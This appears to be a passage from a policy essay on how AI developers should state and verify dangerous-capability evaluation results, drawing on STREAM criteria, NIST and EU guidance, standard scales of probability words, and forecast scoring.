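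To meet the minimum for criterion 1.ii, the report must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly and state whether the developer chose them before running the test. In the standard's example, a score below 60% (the level of science undergraduates) is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more is only some evidence that the model has this skill, and calls for further testing. Failing the test is more informative than passing it because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

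Criterion 4.ii requires a confidence interval or similar measure and, for full credit, the number of runs. In the standard's example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The best run in a related example scores 68.8%. If the 60% rule applied to these scores, a developer could rule the capability out using the average but not the best run. The developer therefore needs to specify in advance which score counts and whether the whole interval has to fall below the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues think the maximum may deserve extra weight for dangerous capabilities, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

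Under criterion 6.ii, a report must state what evidence could have overturned its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. In the criterion's example, a developer would raise its risk rating if the results met any three of five conditions, such as novices gaining at least 30 percentage points or testers getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found no concrete conditions of this kind in three leading reports. Such a rule would answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have changed Anthropic's verdict. However, registering a threshold only stops the developer from moving it later, not from setting it too high. The example's 30 points is three times the rise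 that roughly tripled the annual probability of an attack in Righetti's risk model.

Criterion 6.v requires a report to state whether any notable disagreements arose, even if none did. For full credit, the report must also summarise them and explain how the developer handled them. In the example, three of eight team members dissented, one of them because they wanted a higher risk rating, and an outside panel backed the majority by two to one. Readers should trust that verdict less than a unanimous one, but they can't tell the two apart if the report gives only the verdict.

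STREAM assesses disclosure, so a report could meet all 28 criteria while describing a poor test. Its criteria include conclusions about the level of risk but don't require a probability, so it is more useful for possibility and frequency claims than for claims about harm.

### Guidance from NIST and the European Union

Official guidance in the United States is most developed for frequency claims. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for automated tests and promises guidelines on other types of evaluation later. The draft has sections on setting objectives, running the tests and reporting the results.

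According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Practice 3.1 of the draft covers statistical analysis, 3.2 the sharing of details and data, and 3.3 the reporting of qualified claims. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that do not overgeneralise. Practice 3.2 recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, which would show the variation that an average hides. Practice 1.1 states that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which allows for measures such as pass@k.

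The Princeton researchers want the guidance to go further. They tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They recommend that evaluators run each task several times and not present a single run as proof of reliable capability. This advice is right for someone deciding whether to depend on a model. For a hazardous task, evaluators also need the warning that a model that succeeds only some of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to try again.

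In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations. NIST illustrates this with 22 models and three tests, using a regression method that also estimates each question's difficulty. The claims "30% on this network" and "30% on networks like this" differ in the same way.

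There is much less official guidance on uplift and on how to interpret results. NIST opened its draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment only on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published guidance on automated tests in July, but it excludes the interpretation of results.

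The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.4 of its safety and security chapter commits them to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. They may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. One of the code's examples is a matrix that combines a probability of "unlikely" with a "high" impact. A company could therefore comply by using a word, such as "unlikely", that readers interpret in very different ways.

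Measure 7.2 is stricter and resembles STREAM's criterion on falsification. A developer has to justify in its model report why the risks are acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Under STREAM, the developer should publish these conditions, with hazardous details removed.

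### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have tried to solve this problem by giving words fixed meanings. The US Director of National Intelligence defined terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined its own in its 2010 guidance for authors. The table shows the main terms.

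| ICD 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

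A report that uses words such as "unlikely" has to name its scale, because American intelligence analysts and the IPCC define these words differently. An event with a 40% probability is "unlikely" on the intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's terms also overlap, so an event with a 5% probability is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

Both systems separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC rates confidence on a separate five-step scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. A developer could follow both systems by writing, "We estimate a probability of 1% a year. Our confidence in this figure is low, because nobody has good data on the number of attackers."

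The ICD 203 and IPCC scales are too coarse for catastrophic risks. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year for a bioterrorist epidemic is below ICD 203's lowest band. On the IPCC scale it is "exceptionally unlikely", the same term that applies to an event with a probability of one in a million. Developers who want to use words for such risks would need to define extra bands, for example one for each factor of ten.

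Probability terms need definitions because people interpret them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls that he and his colleagues agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on members of the public in 24 countries. People generally read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, overestimating the probability meant by "very unlikely" and underestimating that meant by "very likely". Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

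Numbers help readers much more when they appear right next to the probability word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Only 32% of interpretations matched the standard when people saw the words alone, compared with 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a range that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word, did not help substantially. A definition of "very low" in an appendix would probably help just as little. Even with numbers in the sentence, a third of the interpretations were outside the intended range, so a report should state the claim as a number and use the word only to support it.

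### Who can check each claim

An outsider can check a possibility claim by replaying the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the target. Running the model again is a weaker check, because a real but rare success may not recur.

The right way to check a frequency claim is to make fresh attempts with the same version, tools and budget. If the first tester saw 12 successes in 40 attempts, a second tester's 8 in 40 would not contradict that result. Two in 40 would be hard to reconcile with it, because chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A fresh trial can check an uplift claim in the same way, but it may take a year, so reanalysing the original participants' anonymised results is a useful first step.

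Probability claims are harder to check because one outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If a developer forecasts a 2% chance of an attack, a rival forecasts 20%, and no attack comes, the outcome is consistent with both forecasts. But people can score many forecasts together using the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one of 50 forecast events happens. Someone who gave each event a 2% chance scores 0.020, and someone who gave each 20% scores 0.052.

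Catastrophes are too rare for developers to check their probability estimates against outcomes. Developers can instead publish forecasts of related events that happen more often, such as how many cyberattacks above a certain size will involve AI, or when testers will find a way past a safeguard. A bad record on those forecasts is a strong reason to distrust a developer's estimate for a catastrophe, though a good record does not prove the estimate right.

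When details are too dangerous to publish, a third party can check them privately. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out hazardous information if they share it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The statement is useful only if readers know what the body examined. For example, "We saw the full list of 20 targets and the logs of all 200 attempts, chose five successes at random and reproduced four" is better than "An external expert reviewed our findings", which could mean almost anything. If a conclusion depends on safeguards, the body also has to inspect the running system, as Anthropic's missing biological classifiers showed.

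### Will anyone read the qualifications?

Most people will see only one sentence from a model report, often after a journalist has shortened it, so more caveats elsewhere in the report will not help them. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticizes Practice 3.3 for addressing technical readers when many of the people who act on test results are not technical.

Developers can put the most important qualification in the main clause. "Model X broke into our practice network in 12 of 40 attempts" is only slightly longer than "Model X can break into networks", and a journalist cannot easily shorten it into a false claim. The remaining conditions can go in the next sentence or a table. Stating uncertainty as a number should lose developers little of their readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van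 der Linden and colleagues found that adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, including in an experiment on the BBC News website, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more.

### Do numbers create false confidence?

This worry is minor for counts, since "12 of 40" is what happened. It is more serious for probabilities of harm, which may rest on guesses. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the worry on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Participants given numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those given estimates in words. But when participants made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the worst forecasters.

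The danger is therefore greater for a report's writers than for its readers. This is a reason to train estimators, have several of them work independently and publish their scores, rather than to hide the figures. Replacing figures with vague words can also make forecasts less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found this consistently when it rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the categories that common probability words represent. A probability with a wide range and a named source is more honest than a number or an adjective alone.

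### Acting on possibility alone

Some people will object that this precision is unnecessary, because a developer should act without waiting for a success rate if a model might help someone kill thousands.

This is correct when the possible harm is severe, the evidence is more than speculation, and waiting would make the harm impossible to prevent. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because the developer cannot take them back. A protective step is also easier to justify if it takes few resources or is easy to reverse. OpenAI's decision in August to restrict work on Astra before it had finished testing met most of these conditions.

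However, the mere possibility of harm is not enough to justify action. Almost any capable model might conceivably contribute to a disaster, so a rule of acting on every possibility would forbid nearly everything. The rule would also contradict itself, since withholding a model from defenders might cause a disaster too. In practice, deciding which possibilities deserve action takes a rough judgement of how probable and how severe the harm is.

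A developer that acts as a precaution can give that as its reason. McCaslin and colleagues include an example in which a developer expects its model to improve after release, adopts stricter monitoring "as a precaution" and commits to full safeguards if credible signs of misuse appear. A fuller version might read:

> We have not shown that the May version of Model X meets our threshold. With its safeguards off, it completed three of the five stages of our test in one of 20 attempts, each costing up to $50. We need about six weeks to measure how often it completes the rest. We are applying the stronger safeguards now because a serious attack during those weeks could do irreversible harm. We will reconsider them if 300 attempts with improved tools produce no complete success.

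A developer who writes these sentences can act just as quickly as one who announces that the model has crossed the threshold, and later readers will not mistake the precaution for a finding. If developers announced a proven capability every time they took a precaution, the public could not tell when a capability had been proved, and repeated false alarms might make people ignore the next warning.

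Stating the reason for restricting access also helps the defenders who don't have it. Astra completed very few exploit-writing tasks without OpenAI's special access, so defenders who lack that access lose a powerful tool. If OpenAI restricts access because of a measured danger, they can ask to see the measurement. If the restriction is a precaution, they can ask how long it will last and what result would end it.
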